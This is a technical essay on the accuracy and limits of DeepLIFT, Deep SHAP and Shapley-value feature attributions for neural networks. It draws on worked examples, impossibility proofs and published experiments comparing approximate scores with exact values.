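The worked example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. They propose that an attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that it always gives identical scores to functionally equivalent networks. To show that DeepLIFT fails this requirement, they move the constant −1 from the last unit to the first:

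ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The proof that this network computes the same function as the original takes two lines:

- If x₁ ≥ 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 = x₁ − 1 = ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the last unit has the same input in both networks.
- If x₁ < 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero, so the last unit's input is not positive in either network and both outputs are 0.

The two runs of the rewritten network, again with input (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), are as follows.

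| Quantity | Reference run | Actual run | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The score of x₁ is 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and the score of x₂ is 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. The scores add up to 1, as they should. But the Shapley values are still 1.5 and −0.5, because they depend only on the function's outputs at four points, and the rewriting didn't change those outputs.

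The error comes from the linear stand-in. For the rewritten network, the stand-in correctly gives 2 at (3, 0). At (0, 1) it gives −1, although the network's output there is 0 and can never be negative. This time the stand-in is wrong at only one mixture, so no other error cancels this one.

If a method scores two equivalent networks differently, at least one set of scores must differ from the Shapley values. But a method that scores equivalent networks the same can still get the Shapley values wrong. Integrated gradients, for example, depends only on the function and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks here, but its scores for the minimum of two numbers differ from the Shapley values.

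Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT fails because the chain rule holds for gradients but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. They write this as an inequality, but the two sides are equal if the intermediate quantity is a single number, because the change in that number cancels. The chain rule fails only when a nonlinear unit combines several inputs, as the last unit in their example does.

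Their axiom has become a standard requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists SHAP as satisfying it and DeepLIFT as failing it. Deep SHAP is named after SHAP but uses DeepLIFT's calculation. New methods still come with a proof that they satisfy the axiom, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does.

### What RevealCancel repairs

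The Rescale rule makes a more serious error on the minimum of two positive numbers, written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With reference (0, 0), it always gives all the credit to the smaller input, as it did for 5 and 3. At (2.99, 3) the scores are 2.99 and 0, and at (3.01, 3) they are 0 and 3. DeepLIFT's inventors had criticised gradients for this kind of jump.

RevealCancel gives each input half the minimum. This is each input's Shapley value, since neither input can raise the output from zero alone, so the equal division is the only correct one for a method that claims to estimate Shapley values. Some would still defend giving all the credit to the smaller number, because only that number limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method does this, call a preference for either division "somewhat subjective".

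RevealCancel also corrects the scores for the rewritten network. The last unit's input has a positive part of 2 and a negative part of −1. Adding the positive part raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average change of 1.5. Adding the negative part leaves the output unchanged if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, for an average change of −0.5. Each part comes from only one feature, so these averages are the features' final scores.

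This success depends on the two features pushing in opposite directions. Consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) at (3, 2), again with reference (0, 0). The output is 1, and neither feature can produce output alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Rescale computes a multiplier of 1/5 and gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. RevealCancel puts both features in the positive pool and gives the same scores as Rescale.

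| Function and input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, (3, 1) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Rewritten network, (3, 1) | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂), (5, 3) | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), (3, 2) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last error is small only because 3 and 2 are close. At (3.9, 1.1) both rules give 0.78 and 0.22, while the Shapley values remain 0.5 and 0.5. The rules give more credit to the feature with the larger contribution, even though a unit like this detects that two features are present together and so needs both.

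Chen and colleagues compared the rules on one such unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), for 100 random inputs with features between −1000 and 1000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. Better grouping therefore helps, but no fast rule can be exact for every network unless P = NP, because calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as Ancona and colleagues point out.

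### Maxima and products

Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to pass credit through max pooling. The libraries credit only the largest signal, which does not generally give Shapley values. An exact rule for each maximum would not fix this either, because a network may compute one large maximum in several steps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that a series of two-input maxima can replace any larger one, and that max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

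In a variant of the contest in which three men win $5 for the highest score, the third man answers 3 questions correctly instead of 0. The table compares the exact Shapley values with those obtained by applying the exact rule to each two-input maximum and combining the results with the chain rule.

| Calculation | Man with 5 | Man with 4 | Man with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
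| max(max(5, 4), 3) | $2.10 | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| max(5, max(4, 3)) | $3.00 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| Winner takes all | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, dividing the outer maximum of 5 and 3 gives $3.50 to the first two men together and $1.50 to the third. The first two then share the $3.50 in the ratio 3 to 2, the correct division of max(5, 4). Each step is exact, but the man with 3 correct answers gets more than the man with 4. RevealCancel gives the same amounts if each maximum is written in the ReLU form, so it also violates implementation invariance.

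The layer-by-layer calculation can also miss the Shapley value when inputs are multiplied. Attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words, multiplies a "value" by a weight that depends on the product of a "query" and a "key". Without the softmax that normally turns these products into weights, the calculation is (q × k) × v. If q, k and v are separate inputs that rise from 0 to 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24 and each input has a Shapley value of 8. The two-factor rule that the libraries use is exact for one product, but applying it twice here gives 12 to v and 6 each to q and k. Computing q × (k × v) instead would give 12 to q.

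Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, built a DeepLIFT-style method for an image network whose units multiply three varying quantities. They prove that averaging the scores over the three possible groupings of these quantities gives the Shapley value for their product, and they use this average as their rule. They state that their scores for the whole network are still not Shapley values. On the trained network, using a single grouping changed the ranking of pixels only slightly (rank correlation of at least 0.99), so this error can be small in practice.

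Some software has no special rule for products. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's multipliers as modified gradients and keeps the ordinary gradient for some operations, as DeepLIFT's public code did. For a product that rises from 0 × 0 to 2 × 3, the ordinary gradient would give each factor 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. An additivity check would detect that error, but every grouping of the three-factor product would pass it.

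### Does it matter if nobody rewrites the network?

A hospital or bank has little reason to move a constant from one layer of its network to another, so a critic might dismiss the rewritten network as a curiosity. Part of this objection is right. Many common rewrites leave Rescale scores unchanged, and merging consecutive linear layers is the clearest case. Let

h = W₁x + b₁ and y = W₂h + b₂

The merged layer is y = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). The constants cancel when we subtract the reference run, so the multipliers from x to y are the entries of W₂W₁ in both versions. Merging doesn't change the values of the nonlinear units elsewhere in either run, so their multipliers also stay the same. The scores can therefore change only when a rewrite is around nonlinear units.

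Engineers merge linear layers in practice. Batch normalisation, which shifts and scales signals to make training easier, is a fixed linear operation once training ends, and software often folds it into the layer before it. This can greatly affect layer-wise relevance propagation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends restructuring networks into a standard form before applying such methods. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that layer-wise relevance propagation picks out the right parts of an image only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and that its success is sensitive to how the model is formulated. Merging linear layers does not cause this problem for the Rescale rule.

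Reordering hidden units doesn't affect Rescale scores either, nor does doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights. These are the most familiar ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that nobody has to rewrite anything, because training itself may arrive at either version. Their example supports this better than they say. For any c between 0 and 1, the network

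ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − c) − (1 − c) − ReLU(x₂))

computes the same function. The original network has c = 0 and the rewritten one has c = 1. All these networks have the same layers and weights, and differ only in two constants. At (3, 1) the Rescale scores are

x₁: (3 − c) / (2 − c)  x₂: −1 / (2 − c)

so x₁ can receive anything from 1.5 to 2. Every value of c gives the same error on every training example, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The starting weights or some detail of the training program would decide which scores a user sees. How often trained networks have this kind of freedom is an empirical question that the example cannot answer.

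Products are a more practical example. Some fast variants of attention omit the softmax so that they can compute (q × k) × v as q × (k × v), which takes much less computation for long texts. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that the rules layer-wise relevance propagation uses for such products violate implementation invariance even in simplified settings.

The objection also does not address the more basic problem that Rescale scores can be wrong for a single network. Someone could have trained the rewritten network in the first place, and its scores would be wrong without any comparison to another network. The scores for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), a single ordinary unit, are wrong as well.

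### Should scores depend on how a network works inside?

Some researchers reject implementation invariance as a requirement. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adopts the axiom but acknowledges that attributions could also depend on a model's implementation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* notes that layer-by-layer methods explain a prediction as messages passing through the network, so the network's structure affects the explanation by design. On this view, the two versions of the worked example deserve different scores because one applies its threshold to x₁ alone and the other applies it after subtracting x₂.

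This is a reasonable defence of a method that aims to describe internal steps. It doesn't justify using Deep SHAP to estimate Shapley values, because those depend only on the function the network computes. Chen and colleagues treat the lack of guaranteed implementation invariance as a limitation. They suggest using Deep SHAP to debug models and find scientific leads, but say that for high-stakes decisions it may be better to use an interpretable model or a method with guarantees, run to completion.

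The scores also describe the network's internal steps poorly. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without implementation invariance, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. A reader who sees 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5 cannot tell where the network applies its threshold, or whether it has one, since the linear function x₁·2/3 − x₂ would receive the same scores. Merging two linear layers removes an internal step without changing any score, so the scores reflect only some differences in mechanism.

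## Proofs about the limits of exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values would avoid the errors of the layer-by-layer rules, but they would still depend on what the calculation puts in place of an absent feature. Even when that choice makes no difference, a reader may not be able to tell from exact values whether raising a feature would raise the output.

### What replaces an absent feature

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a model that ignores its second input, and suppose that x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, as when a staff database stores the same measurement in two columns. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The model's output for this input is 1 and its average output is 0, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1.

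Marginal Shapley values, which some papers call interventional, fill in the absent features with values drawn from the whole background set. Conditional, or observational, Shapley values use only values from inputs that match the explained input on the present features.

| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
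| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional payoffs differ only when x₂ is present alone. The marginal calculation then draws x₁ from all inputs, which gives an average of 0. The conditional calculation draws x₁ only from inputs with x₂ = 1, and all of these have x₁ = 1. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first raises the payoff by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.5.

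Deep SHAP estimates marginal values, which Lundberg and Lee presented as a simplification of their conditional definition. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal definition is the correct one, whether or not the features are independent. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number entered into the program. Age and length of service depend on each other in the world, but a user can change either number alone and see how the program's output changes. Setting some inputs and drawing the rest from their usual distribution gives exactly the marginal payoff. They therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

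Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, also object to conditional values. They propose a Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The copy's score of 0.5 violates this axiom. They also show that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case where no two records share a value for any feature, fixing one feature leaves only the record being explained. Every non-empty set of features then has the same payoff, so all features receive equal scores whatever the model computes.

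The case for conditional values is that they can reveal proxies. A bank may remove ethnicity from its model's inputs and still use a postcode that largely reveals it. Marginal values give ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional values can expose the link. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they also scored body mass index, which the model did not use, it received credit under conditional values.

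Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, conclude that the choice of version depends on the purpose. They tested each version on a task that should suit it. For the marginal version, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of the top features with their means, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the drop in output from setting that feature to its mean.

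Their test for the conditional version used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to include one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. With an Elastic Net, which is also linear but spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal scores could spread the credit too. The advantage of conditional scores in the first experiment therefore came partly from the choice of model.

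Conditional values are not reliably true to the data either. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best prediction of the signal is x₁ − x₂, so a good model uses x₂ even though x₂ is not associated with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that give credit to such "suppressor" variables. This credit is an error only if the reader wants to know which features are associated with the target. A faithful description of the model should include x₂ because the model uses it.

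For explaining how a network reaches its predictions, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument in favoring the marginal version, because x₂ plays no part in the predictions of a network that ignores it. The dispute continues, however, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

### Counting the same feature twice

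Conditional values also depend on which columns count as features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a dataset with features A and B, to which someone adds C, an exact copy of B. Suppose the model multiplies A by B, the two are independent with means of 0, and the input is A = 2, B = 3. Without C, knowing either value alone leaves the average output at 0, so A and B split the output of 6 equally and each receives 3.

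With C included, A adds 6 whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. A's score rises to 4, and B and C receive 1 each. The model's prediction has not changed, but the combined credit for B and its copy has fallen from 3 to 2. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model because only one of them counted C as a feature.

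One repair uses causal knowledge. If B causes C, the calculation can average over only the orders in which B comes before C, which gives C no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

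### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values avoid the problem of copies, but they depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a dataset has a third feature that is always the product of the first two, x₃ = x₁x₂. For the input (2, 1, 2) and the reference (0, 0, 0), the payoff for x₁ and x₂ together is the model's output at (2, 1, 0), even though x₃ must be 2 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1. No such input appears in the training data, so the data don't determine the model's output there.

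The following family of models shows how much this can matter:

f(x) = x₃ + k(x₃ − x₁x₂)

The bracket is zero for every input that can occur, so the models make the same predictions on real data whatever the value of k, but their exact marginal Shapley values differ.

| k | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 | −100 | 202 |

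The scores in the last row add up to 2, as they should. They also correctly describe how the model with k = 100 responds to mixtures of the two inputs, and Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that this is what the program does. But a reader who sees −100 for x₁ would probably conclude that x₁ greatly lowered this prediction, even though the model gives the same output as one that uses only x₃. Conditional values use only inputs that can occur, so they would be identical for all three models.

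Deep SHAP never runs the network on these mixtures, although the Shapley values it estimates depend on them. Kernel SHAP does run the network on them, and this can be exploited. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves fairly on the unrealistic mixtures, so that its Kernel SHAP scores don't show the discrimination.

### Averaging over interactions

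Marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues argue that even then, Shapley values are informative only for models that add up a separate effect for each feature. Their main example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of 0. The average output is zero unless every feature is present, so each feature receives an equal share, f(x)/d, even when the features' values differ.

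For two features with the values 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. The equal scores are fair in one respect, since resetting either feature to 0 removes the whole output. But they don't reflect that adding 1 to the smaller feature raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the larger one raises it by only 0.01.

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom, which requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their separate scores. Without this axiom, one could divide the total equally among all the features that matter. That rule would be useless for a linear model, whose features have separate effects of different sizes. Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features.

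A score can mislead even without an interaction between features. In another of their examples, a model with a single feature computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. This is the model's maximum output, so raising x further lowers it, to 1 at x = 2. Yet the positive score and above-average x suggest that the output would increase.

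Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue, in reply to Kumar and colleagues, that having both marginal and conditional versions of the Shapley value is not a critical flaw because each has its use. Their experiments use linear models, which have no interactions, so they do not address the objection about products.

### A feature that settles the prediction and scores zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, use logic to criticise exact Shapley values. In their example, a college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree has three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether the household is urban, and the student's field (humanities, arts or sciences). It predicts 1 for every honours student. For the others it predicts 0, except for arts students, for whom it predicts 7 if the household is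 urban and 4 if not.

The student has honours status, comes from an urban household and studies sciences, so the prediction is 1. Marques-Silva and Huang look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee this prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here honours status alone guarantees the prediction, so the other two features are irrelevant.

They then calculate exact Shapley values, treating all 12 combinations of features as equally likely. They repeat the calculation for a second tree, which differs only in predicting 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4 for arts students outside the honours programme.

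| Feature | Logically relevant? | Score in the first tree | Score in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | No | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies sciences | No | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first tree, the only relevant feature scores zero and both irrelevant features have non-zero scores. The relevant feature scores zero because its effects cancel exactly over all the orders in which the features can be learned. The average prediction over all students is about 1.42, and learning first that the student is in the honours programme lowers it to 1. Learning this after the field of study raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

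The natural reply is that logical relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction of 1, whereas the Shapley value explains why the prediction is 1 rather than the average of 1.42. The field of study does matter for that comparison, because science students have a lower average than arts students. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) itself distinguishes selecting features that answer a "Why?" question from assigning relative importance.

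This reply justifies the calculation, but not the way people usually interpret the result. Someone who sees a zero beside "honours student" will probably conclude that honours status made no difference to this student's prediction, but changing it would lower the prediction from 1 to 0. The second tree makes the same predictions as the first for every honours student, yet honours status now has the highest score. The score changed only because the two trees make different predictions for arts students outside the programme, and this student is in the programme and does not study arts.

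Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant function of four yes/no variables, so this result doesn't depend on hand-picked examples. More than 99% of the functions showed at least one of the problems on their list. Some of those problems are mild, so the figure sounds worse than it is. For the function "x₁ or x₂", with x₁ on and x₂ off, x₁ alone guarantees the output, but x₂ still scores −1/8. That seems reasonable, since x₂ being off makes the output less likely to be on. None of the four-variable functions showed the complete reversal seen in the student example.

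Other work extends the criticism to larger models and other types of models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading scores for publicly available classifiers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds the same failures in models that predict a quantity rather than a class, including smooth ones, so treating class labels as numbers is not the only cause.

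### Repairing the definition

The critics propose changing the payoff while keeping the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the failures to the payoff, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offers a new one that avoids all the known failures. One payoff of this kind is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, honours status receives 1 and the other features receive 0 in both student trees. The work is still under way, and in July 2026 Marques-Silva presented a version called nuSHAP in a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

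A logic-based payoff would suit someone who wants to know what guarantees a decision. It would not make Deep SHAP's existing scores more accurate, because DeepLIFT passes changes in a numerical output back through the layers without checking what guarantees that output. That check is hard to do for a large network. Scores based on the new payoff would also drop information that some users want, such as the lower average for science students.

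### When a score is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) generalizes such examples into a theorem about what anyone can infer from a score. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the references. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of those models' scores, so if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score for its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP values meet both conditions.

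The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that we can change a function far from the actual input without changing it nearby. ReLU networks easily allow this. Three small networks, each with one input, show why it matters. The actual input is x = 3 and the reference is 0.

| Input | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2.5) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
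| 3 (actual) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Completeness gives x a score of 2 in all three networks. But when x rises from 3 to 3.5, the output rises in the first network, falls in the second and stays the same in the third. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 3, so it can't be used to tell the networks apart.

Suppose a user has to decide from the score whether a small increase in x would raise the output. Any decision rule, even a randomized one, answers "yes" to a score of 2 with some probability p. It is then right about the first network with probability p (its sensitivity) and right about the second with probability 1 − p (its specificity). These add up to 1, the same sum a user would get by random guessing, which here means ignoring the score and answering "yes" with probability p. The theorem shows that no rule that uses only the score can guarantee a higher sum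 for every model in the class.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so it does not imply that the sign of a SHAP score is wrong half the time for networks that people actually train. Training may favour functions that keep rising or keep falling between the reference and the input, in which case the sign would usually be right. But a user who relies on this needs evidence about trained networks, because the properties that define the Shapley value do not provide it.

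Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would bring a person a better decision. Another is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore. The third network in the table shows why this is hard, since x has a score of 2 even though small changes to it have no effect.

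### Whether DeepLIFT meets the conditions

DeepLIFT is complete, because summation-to-delta is the same requirement, but it is not linear in general. The two networks from the previous section, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), are equivalent, so subtracting the second from the first gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. A linear method must therefore give both features a score of zero. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

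The theorem does not strictly cover DeepLIFT, but its argument still applies. The three networks in the table have only one input, so summation-to-delta forces a score of 2 regardless of how the computation is divided among the layers. In the second network, the multipliers of the two ReLUs are 1 and 0.5/3, and the total is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.5/3) = 2. The same happens in a larger network that processes x in its own branch and adds the result at the end. Averaging over a background set doesn't solve the problem, because the functions can be adjusted to have equal averages over the references.

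### Questions that escape the theorem

In a linear model, you can calculate the effect of a small change in a feature from its score. If a feature is 3 above its reference and has a score of 6, each further unit adds 2 to the output. The theorem does not apply to linear models because they are not a rich enough class, since changing such a model's slope in one place changes it everywhere.

For any model, a non-zero marginal Shapley value still shows that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. Deep SHAP does not guarantee even this, because it assigned scores of −0.5 and 0.5 to the two features of the network that always outputs 0.

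The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient doesn't satisfy completeness. At x = 3, the gradients of the three networks are 1, −1 and 0, which correctly describe how each output changes when x increases slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT partly because gradients vanish when a feature has already had its full effect, but a zero gradient is correct if the question is whether slightly increasing the feature would change the output.

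For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, if a loan applicant wants to know whether a smaller loan would be approved, the bank can enter that amount. This simple approach can outperform complicated attribution methods because it measures the quantity in question. However, changing several features together creates many combinations to try, some of which may never occur.

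### The cost of exact values

The following construction shows why computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. Let F be a network that outputs 1 if a list of yes/no inputs satisfies a set of logical conditions, and 0 otherwise. A new network takes one more input, y, and outputs ReLU(F + y − 1), which is 1 only if y is 1 and the conditions hold. Every input has an actual value of 1 and a reference value of 0.

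Each subset of the original inputs now corresponds to one way of answering yes or no to all of them. Adding y to a subset raises the output by 1 if those answers satisfy the conditions, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The Shapley value of y is therefore positive exactly when some set of answers satisfies the conditions. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. So even deciding whether an exact Shapley value is zero can be NP-hard for a ReLU network.

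Exact Shapley values are much easier to compute for some other models. For a linear model, marginal Shapley values take one multiplication per feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for one choice of payoff on decision trees in polynomial time by following the branches instead of listing every subset. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives tractable calculations for tensor networks, which are models built by multiplying large arrays of numbers.

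Conditional Shapley values can take a lot of computation even for linear models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and their exact method takes a number of steps proportional to n³2ⁿ for n features. These steps are needed only once per model, and each explanation after that takes little computation. Without the normality assumption, the analyst also has to estimate how the absent features vary for each subset of known ones, and errors in those estimates carry over into the scores.

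## Experiments where the right answer is known

The proofs show that Deep SHAP's scores can differ from the Shapley values, but not how large the errors are in a trained network. To measure the errors, researchers compare the scores with a reference. Some have computed exact Shapley values for small networks and estimated them for larger ones with very long sampling runs. Others plant a feature in the data or the network, so they know in advance which inputs should receive credit.

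### Exact and sampled Shapley values

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), which is small enough to check by hand. Changing the input from a reference of all zeros to (600, −300, 200, −400) raises the output from 100 to 200.

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 600 | 400 | 600 | 375 |
| x₂ = −300 | −200 | −300 | −171 |
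| x₃ = 200 | 150 | 200 | 125 |
| x₄ = −400 | −250 | −400 | −229 |

The unit is on in both runs, so Rescale passes every contribution through unchanged. But some mixtures of the two inputs switch the unit off, which makes the exact values smaller. The root mean squared error, a typical size of error per feature, is 137 for Rescale and 25 for RevealCancel. Rescale, RevealCancel and the exact values all put the features in the same order, so the rank correlation between any two of them is 1. Rescale therefore correctly identifies which feature matters most here, but the 600 it assigns to x₁ is 50% higher than the true contribution.

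Ancona and colleagues used both measures on trained networks. Their smallest network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease, on a scale from 0 to 176, from a patient's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. These 18 inputs have 2¹⁸ subsets, so one exact explanation took 262,144 network evaluations. Ancona and colleagues computed exact values for 100 test cases, with zero as the reference.

Ancona and colleagues compared these values with the scores from both DeepLIFT rules, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time. All four were less accurate than DASP, an estimator they had designed themselves. They left out Deep SHAP because, with a fixed reference of zero, it performs the same calculation as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The Rescale result therefore applies to Deep SHAP in that setting, but not necessarily when Deep SHAP averages over a background set.

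DASP accounts for the mixtures that Rescale leaves out. For each feature and each possible group size, it treats the choice of the other features present as random. The sums entering the first layer then have approximately normal distributions, and DASP passes their means and variances through the rest of the network. Its estimate is the change in mean output when the feature is added, averaged over group sizes. With 18 inputs this takes about 18² = 324 network evaluations, each requiring roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one. Using only some of the group sizes reduces the number of evaluations.

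For larger inputs, Ancona and colleagues estimated the right answer by sampling until the values settled. They ran about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 simulated DNA sequences and used about six million evaluations for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. On the DNA task, the most accurate backward-pass method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that DeepLIFT's inventors chose for their own DNA network, but DASP was more accurate. DASP was also clearly more accurate on the digits than the faster methods, which Ancona and colleagues call "fast but coarse" approximators.

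Ancona and colleagues plot the errors instead of listing them. They were also promoting a rival method, DASP, but the exact values and long sampling runs they compared against did not depend on it, so the comparison did not favour DASP by design. The networks were small even for 2019, and errors could grow or partly cancel in deeper ones.

In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) measured the error of Deep SHAP itself. They designed ShapNets, networks made of small modules that each compute the Shapley values of a few inputs, usually two to four. A shallow ShapNet has one layer of modules and produces exact Shapley values for its own predictions, while a deep one has several layers. They then applied Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP to trained ShapNets, and calculated the error as the sum of the absolute errors, divided by the number of features and by the sum of the Shapley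 values.

| Data and type of ShapNet | Features | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples | Kernel SHAP, default (over 2,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, deep | 16 | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Synthetic, shallow | 16 | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Yeast, deep | 8 | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Yeast, shallow | 8 | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, deep | 30 | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Breast cancer, shallow | 30 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

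An error of 0.307 with eight features means that the absolute errors add up to about 2.5 times the total that the scores are supposed to split among the features. This measure may exaggerate the problem, because when positive and negative Shapley values nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it makes even a small error look huge. In one set of untrained networks, Kernel SHAP's average error by this measure was 213,000 at its default setting, compared with 0.00003 for Deep SHAP.

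The yeast data give the cleanest comparison, because eight features have only 256 subsets and Wang and colleagues could evaluate them all. Deep SHAP's error was about 20 times that of Kernel SHAP with 77 samples for the deep networks, and about 40 times for the shallow ones. For the breast cancer data, the right answer came from a longer run of Kernel SHAP, which may favour the shorter runs of the same method.

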